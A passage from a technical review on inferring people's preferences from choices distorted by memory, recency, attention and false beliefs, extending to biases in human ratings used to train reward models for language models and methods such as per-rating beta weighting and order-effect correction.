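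Using the wrong fixed $\beta$ is also a different problem from using a fixed $\beta$ when it should vary, because rescaling the rewards can't correct for a person who is reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. Horter and colleagues trained reward models on feedback in which three out of four responses to each question were biased, and a version that adjusted $\beta$ for each question did far better than versions with any fixed value they tried.

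More data doesn't correct a wrong model either. In the 2026 paper, a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective of the task, and the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations the observer collects. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other sources of information and designing methods that tolerate a wrong model. They cite a 2021 algorithm by Viano and colleagues that reduces the harm when the observer's transition probabilities are wrong.

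### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies score the observer. Suppose a grid contains a square worth 10, another worth 6 and a pit worth −8, and an observer gets both rewards right but infers that the pit is worth only −2. If the best route doesn't go near the pit, the observer scores 100% on Shah and colleagues' measure. Its squared error on Hong and colleagues' measure is 36, and it does badly on Chan and colleagues' measure because it assigned little probability to the true reward function.

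Shah and colleagues' observer also had more information. It saw what the demonstrator would do from every square, which makes the best square easy to find, while Chan and colleagues' observer saw at most 30 steps at a time. But Chan and colleagues gave their observer a perfect model of the bias to find out how much it could help, and they note that Shah and colleagues attributed their own limited gains to the network's weaknesses.

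The right score depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. Hong and colleagues avoided scoring performance because people usually infer a reward function to use it in a new environment, where an error that was harmless in the old one can do harm. Suppose an assistant moves to a grid where a shortcut saves time worth 1 but has a 20% chance of ending in the pit. The assistant estimates that the pit is worth −2, which makes the expected loss 0.4 and the shortcut seem worthwhile. The true expected loss is 1.6, more than the shortcut saves, so the assistant that scored 100% in the first grid will send the person the wrong way in the second.

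## Can recall and recency be modelled directly?

Most of the simulated people in those studies kept the same beliefs while the observer watched, but real people's beliefs change with experience. An observer who knows what has happened to someone could try to calculate the resulting belief instead of assuming a fixed degree of confidence.

Suppose the true chance of a fall on the path is 0.2. Arriving safely is worth 1, a fall is worth $-c$ and staying home is worth 0. A walker starts with the correct belief and updates it by the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The walker sees someone cross the path every day, so the belief changes even when the walker stays home. A walker who believes the chance of a fall is $q$ sets out when $c$ is below $(1-q)/q$.

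| What the walker has seen since starting at 0.20 | Believed chance of a fall | What setting out implies | Exponent that gives the same belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | $c$ is below 4 | 1 |
| One fall | 0.44 | $c$ is below about 1.3 | About 0.2 |
| Five safe crossings | 0.034 | $c$ is below about 29 | About 2.4 |

If $c$ is 8, the walker stays home after the fall but sets out after the five safe crossings. No fixed exponent $n$ can explain both choices, because staying home requires $c > 4^n$ and setting out requires $c < 4^n$. An observer who assumes a fixed exponent must conclude that the walker now minds falling less, or that one of the choices was a random error. An observer who applies the error-correction rule can explain both choices with any $c$ between 1.3 and 29. This range is wide but contains the true value, and more days of watching would narrow it.

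The advantage disappears if the error-correction rule is wrong. People's choices after rare events follow a wavy pattern that the rule doesn't predict. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes another regularity, "surprise triggers change", in which any surprising result makes people more likely to switch options. A walker who had been staying home might therefore set out just after seeing a fall, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the walker hardly minds falling.

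### Memories that fade

Instance-based learning is a more detailed model of recency. The person stores each experience as an instance, made up of a situation, an action and an outcome. Each instance has an activation, which represents how readily it comes to mind. *Credit Assignment* (2023) uses a simple version that depends only on how recently and how often the person has met the instance, plus random noise. Without the noise, the activation of instance $i$ at time $t$ is

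$$A_i = \ln \sum_{t'} (t-t')^{-d}$$

where each $t'$ is a time when the person met it and $d$ sets how fast memories fade. The probability of retrieving the instance, and the value of an action, are then

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}, \qquad V = \sum_i P_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the remembered outcome. *SpeedyIBL* (2021) describes $V$ as an expected value that uses a "cognitive probability". In a model of preference inference, $P_i$ would replace the true chance of each outcome.

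Suppose the walker remembers one crossing on each of the last five days, including one fall. With $d = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, the believed chance of a fall is 31% if it happened yesterday and 14% if it happened five days ago. With $\tau = 0.35$, these figures drop to 9% and less than 1%, because a lower $\tau$ gives more weight to the outcome with the higher activation. A walker with the lower $\tau$ neglects the rare event, as the students in Haifa did when they learned about gambles by sampling.

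Memories last much longer in this model than under the error-correction rule. With $d = 0.5$, an outcome from 100 days ago still has a tenth of the weight of yesterday's, whereas with a learning rate of 0.3 it has practically none.

*Instance-Based Learning* (Gonzalez and Dutt, 2011) applied one such model to free-sampling tasks like the one in Haifa and to tasks in which every choice counts. The model outperformed the best models other researchers had built for each task separately. Critics objected that some of the evidence was averaged across people. People who draw few samples tend to explore more, so the average can show a gradual shift from exploring to exploiting that individuals don't generally make. This is a serious problem for preference inference, which usually concerns one person at a time.

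### Bringing the worst outcome to mind

Recency doesn't explain why people remember a car accident better than a routine drive home. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) argues that thinking more often about extreme outcomes is a good use of limited time. Its example is a game of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, in which the thrill of surviving is valued at 1 and death at minus one billion. A person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities would have to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time.

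Under their alternative, utility-weighted sampling, the probability that outcome $o$ comes to mind is

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)|$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $u$ is the gain or loss in utility. (The full version measures utility from the average outcome of similar past decisions, which is 0 here.) Death is now the first outcome to come to mind more than 99.99% of the time, so imagining a single outcome is enough. To correct partly for the biased sample, the person gives each imagined outcome a weight of $1/|u(o)|$.

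Lieder and colleagues tested the prediction that people overestimate how often extreme events happen. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across the events, the rank correlation between extremity and overestimation was 0.46. People overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving home by 52%. But murder is also much rarer than moving home, and people tend to overestimate rare events even when they aren't extreme. Better evidence comes from experiments Lieder and colleagues cite, in which people overestimated the frequency of extreme outcomes compared with equally frequent moderate ones.

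The model has an unexpected consequence for the walker with a $c$ of 8. The probability that a fall comes to mind is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 8}{0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the walker imagines only one outcome before answering, their estimate of the chance of a fall will average 67%. Their choice is much better than their estimate, because the weights cancel the size of the utilities and the walker only has to check whether good or bad outcomes came to mind more often. A fall is more likely to come to mind when $c$ is above 4, which is exactly when someone with accurate beliefs would stay home.

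An observer who asked this walker for a probability could therefore badly misjudge $c$. The walker sets out a third of the time. If the observer assumes that the choice is based on a belief of 67%, setting out seems to show that $c$ is below 0.5. The observer has then corrected for an exaggeration that the walker's way of choosing had already allowed for.

Like the formula for optimism, the probabilities of what comes to mind depend on the person's utilities, so the observer must recalculate them for every candidate reward function. But doubling every reward leaves them unchanged, which avoids one of the problems with the optimism formula.

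### Recall by similarity

The way a person frames a question also affects what they remember. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, model a person who compares two hypotheses by searching memory for examples of each. When the person thinks about hypothesis $H$, the probability of recalling experience $e$ is

$$r(e,H) = \frac{S(e,H)}{\sum_{u} S(u,H)}$$

where $S(e,H)$ is the average similarity between $e$ and the examples of $H$, and the sum covers every experience in memory. The person discards memories that don't fit the hypothesis, then compares how many examples of each one they found. The denominator produces interference, because thinking about one hypothesis can bring up examples of the other.

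Suppose the walker's memory contains 20% falls and 80% safe crossings, and crossings with the same outcome are four times as similar as crossings with different outcomes. Thinking about a fall then retrieves one with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/4} = 0.5$$

Thinking about a safe crossing retrieves one with probability 0.94. The believed chance of a fall is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.94), or 35%. If the safe crossings resemble each other no more than they resemble the falls, the believed chance rises to 38%.

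Bordalo and colleagues showed students at Bocconi University 40 words, 40% of them animals, and then asked for the chance that a randomly chosen word was an animal. When the other words were all people's names, the students overestimated this chance by an average of 1 percentage point. When the other words had nothing in common, they overestimated it by 12.7 points. Animals were equally common in both cases, but the unrelated words were harder to recall as a group. When the question listed men's and women's names separately, the estimate for animals fell by 2.1 points. Students who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher estimates.

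A confidence exponent can't reproduce the larger error, which turned a 40% chance into about 53% and so reversed which outcome seemed likelier.

The model also explains how someone can exaggerate one rare danger and forget another. Walkers who ask themselves whether they'll slip on the ice can easily imagine slipping, so they will probably overestimate the chance. But if they only ask whether the walk could go badly, they may not think of the ice, because a rare accident has little in common with most bad walks. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which question the walker considered.

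### What the observer would need to know

These models use a rule to capture some of how availability and recency depend on context. But the observer has to supply the context, starting with a record of what the person has seen. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) gives an example in which people judge whether emails are phishing attempts. Before each prediction, the researchers fill the model's memory with the participant's actual actions and results.

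A laboratory computer keeps such a record automatically. Outside the laboratory, the record is harder to keep because people also learn from friends, the news and events from years ago. Bordalo and colleagues point out that people in New York may have heard of fewer tornado deaths than people in Des Moines. Public records can sometimes stand in for private experience, as stock returns did in the research on investors, but they would be little use for working out who has slipped on a particular path.

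The observer also needs enough choices to separate memory from preference. The walker with a $c$ of 8 and a learning rate of 0.3 can at first behave the same as another with a $c$ of 5 and a learning rate of 0.2. If both start from a belief of 0.20 and see a fall, both set out again after four safe crossings, because the first minds falling more but also forgets faster. If the next crossing ends in a fall, the first walker stays home for another four safe crossings and the second for only three.

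The changing beliefs can therefore help the observer, because they vary the perceived risk while the person's preferences stay the same. This is an advantage over the fixed exponent, which can't be separated from $c$ by watching someone face different risks. But the observer needed a second fall to tell these two walkers apart, even though they made no random errors and their starting belief was known. Inference would be harder with an instance-based model, which adds a second memory parameter, and with real people, who make random errors.

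Few people make enough similar choices for an observer to fit these parameters from scratch in every new task, so the parameters also need to carry over between tasks. There is some evidence that the form of the model carries over. *Instance-based Learning: A General Model of Repeated Binary Choice* reports relatively accurate predictions from the same model in three tasks, including one where the payoffs changed over time. But all three involved repeated choices between two options, so they are much more alike than a navigation task and a decision about savings.

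### Finding a bias in someone who has none

A record of choices and outcomes can still mislead an observer who uses the wrong learning model. To test whether someone learns more from good results than from bad ones, researchers usually fit an error-correction rule with a separate constant learning rate for each. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that this method finds the same bias in a simulated learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

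The learner chooses repeatedly between two options, each with an unknown but fixed chance of paying, and sees what both would have paid. If every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the learner's estimates follow the error-correction rule with a learning rate of

$$\frac{1}{t+3}$$

after $t$ outcomes. The rate is the same for good and bad news, but it falls from 1/3 at the start to 1/13 after ten outcomes. When Godara fitted constant learning rates to this learner's choices, they appeared to show a positivity bias (learning more from good results for the chosen option) and a confirmation bias (also learning more from bad results for the rejected one).

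The false result arises because confirmation bias and Bayesian learning both make a learner switch options less often. With confirmation bias, selective learning pushes the estimates for the two options apart, while in Bayesian learning each new result changes the estimates less than the one before. A model with constant learning rates cannot represent these shrinking changes, so when it is fitted to a Bayesian learner's choices, the low switching rate appears as confirmation bias. Godara also cites a 2018 study by Katahira in which a tendency to repeat choices was enough to produce a similar false result.

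Godara then compared the models on data from real people. He used a score that penalises models with more parameters, where lower is better. The Bayesian model averaged 22.1 and a model with a confirmation bias averaged 23.3, a small difference given the standard deviation of 11 or 12 between people. The Bayesian model described most participants best, but the most flexible biased model fitted better when he ignored the penalty. He suggests that people's behaviour may combine some bias with a falling learning rate, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

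He also proposes an experiment that could distinguish a Bayesian learner from a biased one. Suppose both options pay half the time. The Bayesian learner's estimates will approach 50%, while the biased learner might come to believe that their favourite pays 70% of the time. The experimenter could then train each learner separately on a third option that pays 60% of the time, and have them choose between it and their favourite. The Bayesian learner should usually choose the new option, and the biased learner the favourite.

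The mistake could easily carry over to preferences. If someone returns to a restaurant after a bad meal, an observer who attributes this to confirmation bias will treat the return as weak evidence that the person likes the food. But if the person has eaten there 50 times, one bad meal should change their opinion very little.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

Attention can distort a plan in much the same way as memory, since a danger that someone doesn't consider can't affect what they do. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to work out from people's actions what they tend to overlook. In their model, a driver picks a set of objects $C$ to pay attention to, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking each set is

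$$P(C) \propto e^{\,V(C)\,-\,|C|\,+\,H(C)}$$

Here $V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan would actually turn out, $|C|$ is the number of objects (a measure of mental effort), and $H(C)$ represents habit. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. A weight for each kind of object sets the strength of these habits, and the observer looks for the weights that make the driver's actions most probable.

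This type of error is more specific than misplaced confidence, because a driver who overlooks ice can still judge every other danger correctly.

Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers in small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They could estimate the drivers' habits about ice and cones well from 125 trips each. Habits about parked cars were harder to estimate because they had less effect on the drivers' behaviour. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually took parked cars into account whatever their habits.

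They also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and allowed random errors, a different discount rate and a bonus for driving on ice. The closest match was more erratic than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly used one patch of ice, whereas the driver had used two about equally. An unrestricted reward function could still have fitted the behaviour perfectly.

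In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulated 215 drivers who each noticed only one other vehicle per trip. The drivers differed in how much they favoured vehicles with particular headings or courses. The method reliably recovered these habits from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

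Twelve minutes is encouragingly little data, but the test conditions were favourable. A trained program did the driving, and the observer used the same model of attention that had generated the trips. The simulated drivers never changed what they attended to during a trip. Most importantly, the observer already knew the rewards. As future work, Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together and testing the method on human drivers.

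### Models trained on many people's choices

Another approach is to learn from a large amount of data how people choose, without specifying how memory or attention works. Shah and colleagues' network learned from one kind of simulated demonstrator at a time. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, described in words. They report that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and that it also predicted choices in some tasks with a different story or structure.

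*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's performance on the two-step task, which tests whether people plan ahead or repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.51, equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 60%. When it played the task itself, it also reproduced the human mixture of planning and repeating, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and that it could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

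A model can help infer preferences without resembling the mind, but it must do more than predict what people will do next. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the method that best predicted the behaviour of overconfident demonstrators inferred worthless rewards. Bayes' rule requires the probability of a choice under each candidate reward function, so the model must also predict how the same person would behave if they wanted something else.

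Experiments could provide some of this information, because participants often know exactly what earns them points or money. A model trained on their choices might learn how people with a known goal respond to a series of outcomes. An observer could then describe the path and the recent falls to the model, once with a mild penalty for falling and once with a severe one, and check which penalty makes the walker's choice more probable. This would work only if the model's predictions held for penalties far larger than those in its training data. People who have risked a few points in an experiment may behave very differently when they could break a leg.

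## What has been tried with real choices and with human ratings of AI outputs?

Nobody can directly observe what a real person wants, so Evans and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. They showed people the routes of imaginary agents, asked them to explain the routes, and compared these explanations with the model's.

The model applies Bayes' rule to full descriptions of an agent instead of reward functions alone. A description includes how much the agent likes each restaurant, which restaurants it believes are open, how often it makes random errors and how it treats delay. A time-inconsistent agent divides the value of a meal by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the restaurant and $k$ is the strength of the bias. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that these values will change as it gets closer, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a detour to avoid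 temptation.

In one scenario, an agent called Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the same donut chain is slightly closer to where she started. If she had simply wanted donuts, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she had wanted only the café, she would have kept walking.

Temptation can explain the route, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose donuts are worth 5 to Alice, the café is worth 9 and $k$ is 1. One donut shop is four steps away, the other is five and the café is seven. At the start, the closer shop has a discounted value of 5/5 = 1 and the café 9/8 = 1.13, so she heads for the café. Four steps later, the second donut shop is one step away, with a value of 5/2 = 2.5, and the café is three steps away, with a value of 9/4 = 2.25, so she goes into the donut shop. With the other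 numbers fixed, the explanation works only if the café is worth between 8 and 10. An observer who accepts it therefore learns that Alice prefers the café, and by roughly how much.

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew all the facts and had gone to the café twice before. One group saw Alice's route and the other saw an agent take a detour around the donut shop. Both groups gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
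- They asked another 71 people to explain one of the routes in their own words, without telling them what the agent knew or liked. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. False beliefs (for example, Alice didn't know about the closer shop) and simple preferences scored higher than temptation, which fits only a narrow range of values.
- They showed 50 people the agent mentioned earlier, who chose donuts twice and the café once. Of these people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, compared with the model's probability of 59%.

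The last comparison is weaker than it looks. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, confidence and the share of participants who chose the café. If every participant had been 59% sure, all of them would have chosen it.

Agreement with human observers shows that the model explains behaviour much as people do. People have a lot of practice at this in everyday settings, so their agreement is some evidence that the explanations are sensible. But Alice is imaginary, so there are no real preferences to check the explanations against. Human observers can also share the mistake they are supposed to detect. Someone who believes that K is more common as a first letter than as a third won't notice anything wrong when another person acts on that belief. Evans and colleagues call for standards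 other than human inferences.

Their model also leaves out memory biases. Its agents can start with a false belief, but they revise it by Bayes' rule, so they never give recent evidence too much weight.

### From ratings to a reward model

Developers of language models use people's choices between two answers to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the usual method, which adjusts the program to minimise

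$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. The penalty is 0.13 if the program scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

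The formula has no term for what the rater remembered or believed. A rater may remember the second answer better because they have just read it, and the end of a long conversation better than its middle. One glaring error may come to mind more easily than ten correct sentences. A rater with a false belief about the subject may reject the accurate answer.

### Order and memory in human raters

In Wang and colleagues' data, people preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest recency as one explanation, but note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If order explained the whole gap, it would have changed the result in about 2.5% of tasks, on net.

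Showing people the same pair in both orders is a better test. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and human raters were more than 90% consistent on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time in about 28,000 comparisons with randomised positions. This is evidence against a recency bias only if people saw the answers in the randomised order. If someone shuffled the answers after people had chosen, the result would be about 50% whatever the raters' bias.

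The evidence for recency is a little stronger when people rate whole conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ratings of each turn of a chatbot conversation with ratings of the whole. Later turns generally had more influence on the overall rating, which the paper calls a possible recency bias. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn counted for more than success in earlier turns. However, this may be reasonable, since someone who asks for a restaurant and finally gets a good suggestion has got what they wanted.

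Earlier items can also affect later ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they scored the next one as less subjective than they otherwise might have. This is a contrast effect like the one in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, though it is only one person's impression. The layout and order of questions matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive when that question shared a screen with one about hate speech, but only 33.8% under one ordering of the two questions. Neither study involved AI outputs.

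Raters may be unable to report such influences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials each, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised details of the rejected answer. This suggests that a rater's stated reasons are poor evidence of what drove the choice, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Wu also cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position.

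Even a small order effect could matter if it mostly changes close decisions. In Wang and colleagues' data, 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap came from answers that people rated only slightly better. Wu trained reward models on data in which some labels (records of which answer was preferred) had been reversed. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when they came from the most closely matched pairs than from the clearest ones. The damage can also be hard to notice, since reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

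*PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when AI judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The three AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second answer, and one chose it over 60% of the time. Since the direction of the order effect varies between AI judges, we can't use their results to infer how people behave.

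### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the usual choice formula but reduce the influence of ratings that seem biased. An AI judge looks at the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The value of $\beta$ for that rating is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\tau - D)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $m$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. For the larger of their two datasets, they set $\tau$ to 0.4 and $m$ to 30. A rating with a $D$ of 0.3 therefore has a $\beta$ of about 0.95, and one with a $D$ of 0.5 has a $\beta$ of about 0.05. The reward model multiplies the difference between the two scores by $\beta$, so when $\beta$ is close to 0, the rating has almost no effect on training.

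The judge assesses both the situation and the chosen answer. This matters because a tricky question can still get a sensible response that is worth learning from. In a test on the smaller dataset, a version that used only the situation got 9.4% of questions right, compared with 54.6% for a version that used only the chosen answer.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and sunk costs. The larger one, CogBias, has 30,000 test cases on 30 biases and comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they considered a social bias.

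No human raters took part. Horter and colleagues paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question and generated the labels themselves, usually with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, which then answered new questions. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer on 42.4% of the CogBias questions. Afterwards, its accuracy depended heavily on how they had set $\beta$:

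| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Adjusting $\beta$ gave 49.2% accuracy on BRU when there were three biased labels for every correct one, compared with about 10% for fixed values. This accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Training on CogBias did not significantly change performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

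The method depends on how well the judge detects bias. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its verdicts where it was systematically wrong. For the four biases on which it did little better than chance, adjusting $\beta$ improved accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The judge may also have the biases it is meant to detect, since Malberg and colleagues found evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 language models they tested. But recognising a bias in someone else's choice may be easier than avoiding it.

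BRU includes neither availability nor recency. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the CogBias list came from a catalogue of 188 biases and favours frequently cited ones that matter for managers' decisions. Horter and colleagues don't discuss availability or recency separately, and an average over 29 biases is weak evidence about any one of them.

The judge can detect a biased answer from its text, for example when the answer ignores a base rate. It cannot detect recency bias from a rater's choice alone, since a rater could prefer the second answer either on its merits or because it is fresh in their mind. To tell the difference, the judge would need a record of what the rater had read and in what order.

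### When most raters make the same mistake

Adjusting $\beta$ for each rating can handle context, because the same rater can get a high $\beta$ on one question and a low one on the next. It also seems to correct shared mistakes, since the method worked when three out of four labels were wrong, but it relies on the remaining labels being correct.

Suppose a question has a correct answer and a biased one, and three of its four labels favour the biased answer. If all four labels have a $\beta$ of 1, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 for all four widens the gap to 11 points but leaves the biased answer ahead, which is why no fixed value helped. If the label favouring the correct answer has a $\beta$ of 0.95 and the others 0.05, the correct answer comes out about 2.5 points ahead.

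Now suppose all four labels favour the biased answer. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, they still raise its score, but more slowly. With a $\beta$ of 0, the reward model learns nothing from them. It could still get the question right by learning from correct labels on similar questions, but not if raters make the same mistake on those too. Reversing the labels would require a negative $\beta$, which the formula doesn't allow, and the preference would then come from the judge instead of the raters.

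Ordinary quality checks can make this worse. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair and kept only the three most similar ratings. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, and it raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. But if three of four raters share a false belief, this method discards the correct rating. High agreement can therefore result from a shared error as well as from a shared preference.

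### Modelling the order effect

When researchers know what form an error takes, they can correct it even if every rater makes it. *DIAL* (2026) does this for order effects in AI judges, using a model that statisticians developed in the 1970s. It adds one term to the choice formula:

$$P(\text{choose the first answer}) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2 + b)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the qualities of the answers as the judge sees them. A positive $b$ favours the first answer and a negative $b$ the second. The same model could apply to human raters.

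Suppose people choose answer A 50% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. The log odds are 0 and 0.85. Their average, 0.42, is the real difference in quality, and the order effect $b$ is −0.42. Without an order effect, people would choose A 60% of the time.

This works because a computer can record the order of the answers. Availability would be much harder to correct in the same way, because a computer can't record which memories an answer brought to the rater's mind.

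Randomising the order achieves much of this without a model. If half the raters see A first and half see it second, 60% will choose A overall. The order still affects individual ratings, but it no longer consistently favours either answer.

### Changing the question or the interface

Researchers can try to get raters to behave more like the model, instead of fitting a model to the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a grid. People can judge such a path by the rewards collected along it or by how good the decisions were. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination does well on rewards but badly on decisions.

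The researchers taught everyone the true rewards, then tried to steer different groups towards one of the two measures:

| Intervention | People per group | Judging by rewards collected | Judging by quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the calculated measure for each path | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Training people to use the measure | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
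| Training people in one task and testing them in another | 10 | Significant shift | No clear difference |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant but small shift | Not significant |

Showing people the calculated measure isn't practical when the rewards are unknown, because the calculation requires them. Training people is practical but tires them, which may be why training in the harder measure didn't carry over to a new task. Rewording the question is the easiest option but the least reliable. In a version of the grid with random events, neither new question significantly shifted people towards its intended measure, and one shifted them towards a different measure.

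These interventions concern what raters are trying to judge, and none was designed to reduce availability or recency. An interface meant to help raters remember could keep the whole conversation visible or ask for a rating after every turn. Rating every turn might increase recency, however, because Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts more of it when people revise a judgement after every item.

### What raters expect to happen next

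Raters can also have false beliefs about how an unfinished course of action will continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes scoring an unfinished path by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward collected so far, and $V(s_T)$ is the reward the rater expects after the path ends. The observer estimates both from the rater's choices. A false expectation becomes part of $V$, so it needn't distort the reward function. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the mistake in advance, so it could handle false beliefs that a confidence exponent can't represent.

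The paper tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew how the grid worked, and the other falsely believed that it wrapped around. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing only paths that ended in the same place made learning faster, because the rater's expectations then added the same amount to both scores and cancelled out.

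The simulated people kept the same expectations throughout and chose according to the formula. Random errors did no lasting harm, because each person still chose the path they preferred more than half the time. According to the paper, choices must meet this condition to reveal preferences. Real raters would not meet it if they mostly chose the wrong answer for some reason other than their expectations.

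The method is also hard to apply to language models as developers usually train them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most of this training uses single-step decisions. A rater who prefers a reply that asks a clarifying question may like being asked, or may expect a better answer to follow. A choice between two replies to the same prompt reveals only the combined value of the reply and what the rater expects next, so it fits either explanation. Comparing finished conversations would remove the need to guess how they continue, but raters would have to remember everything that came before the end.
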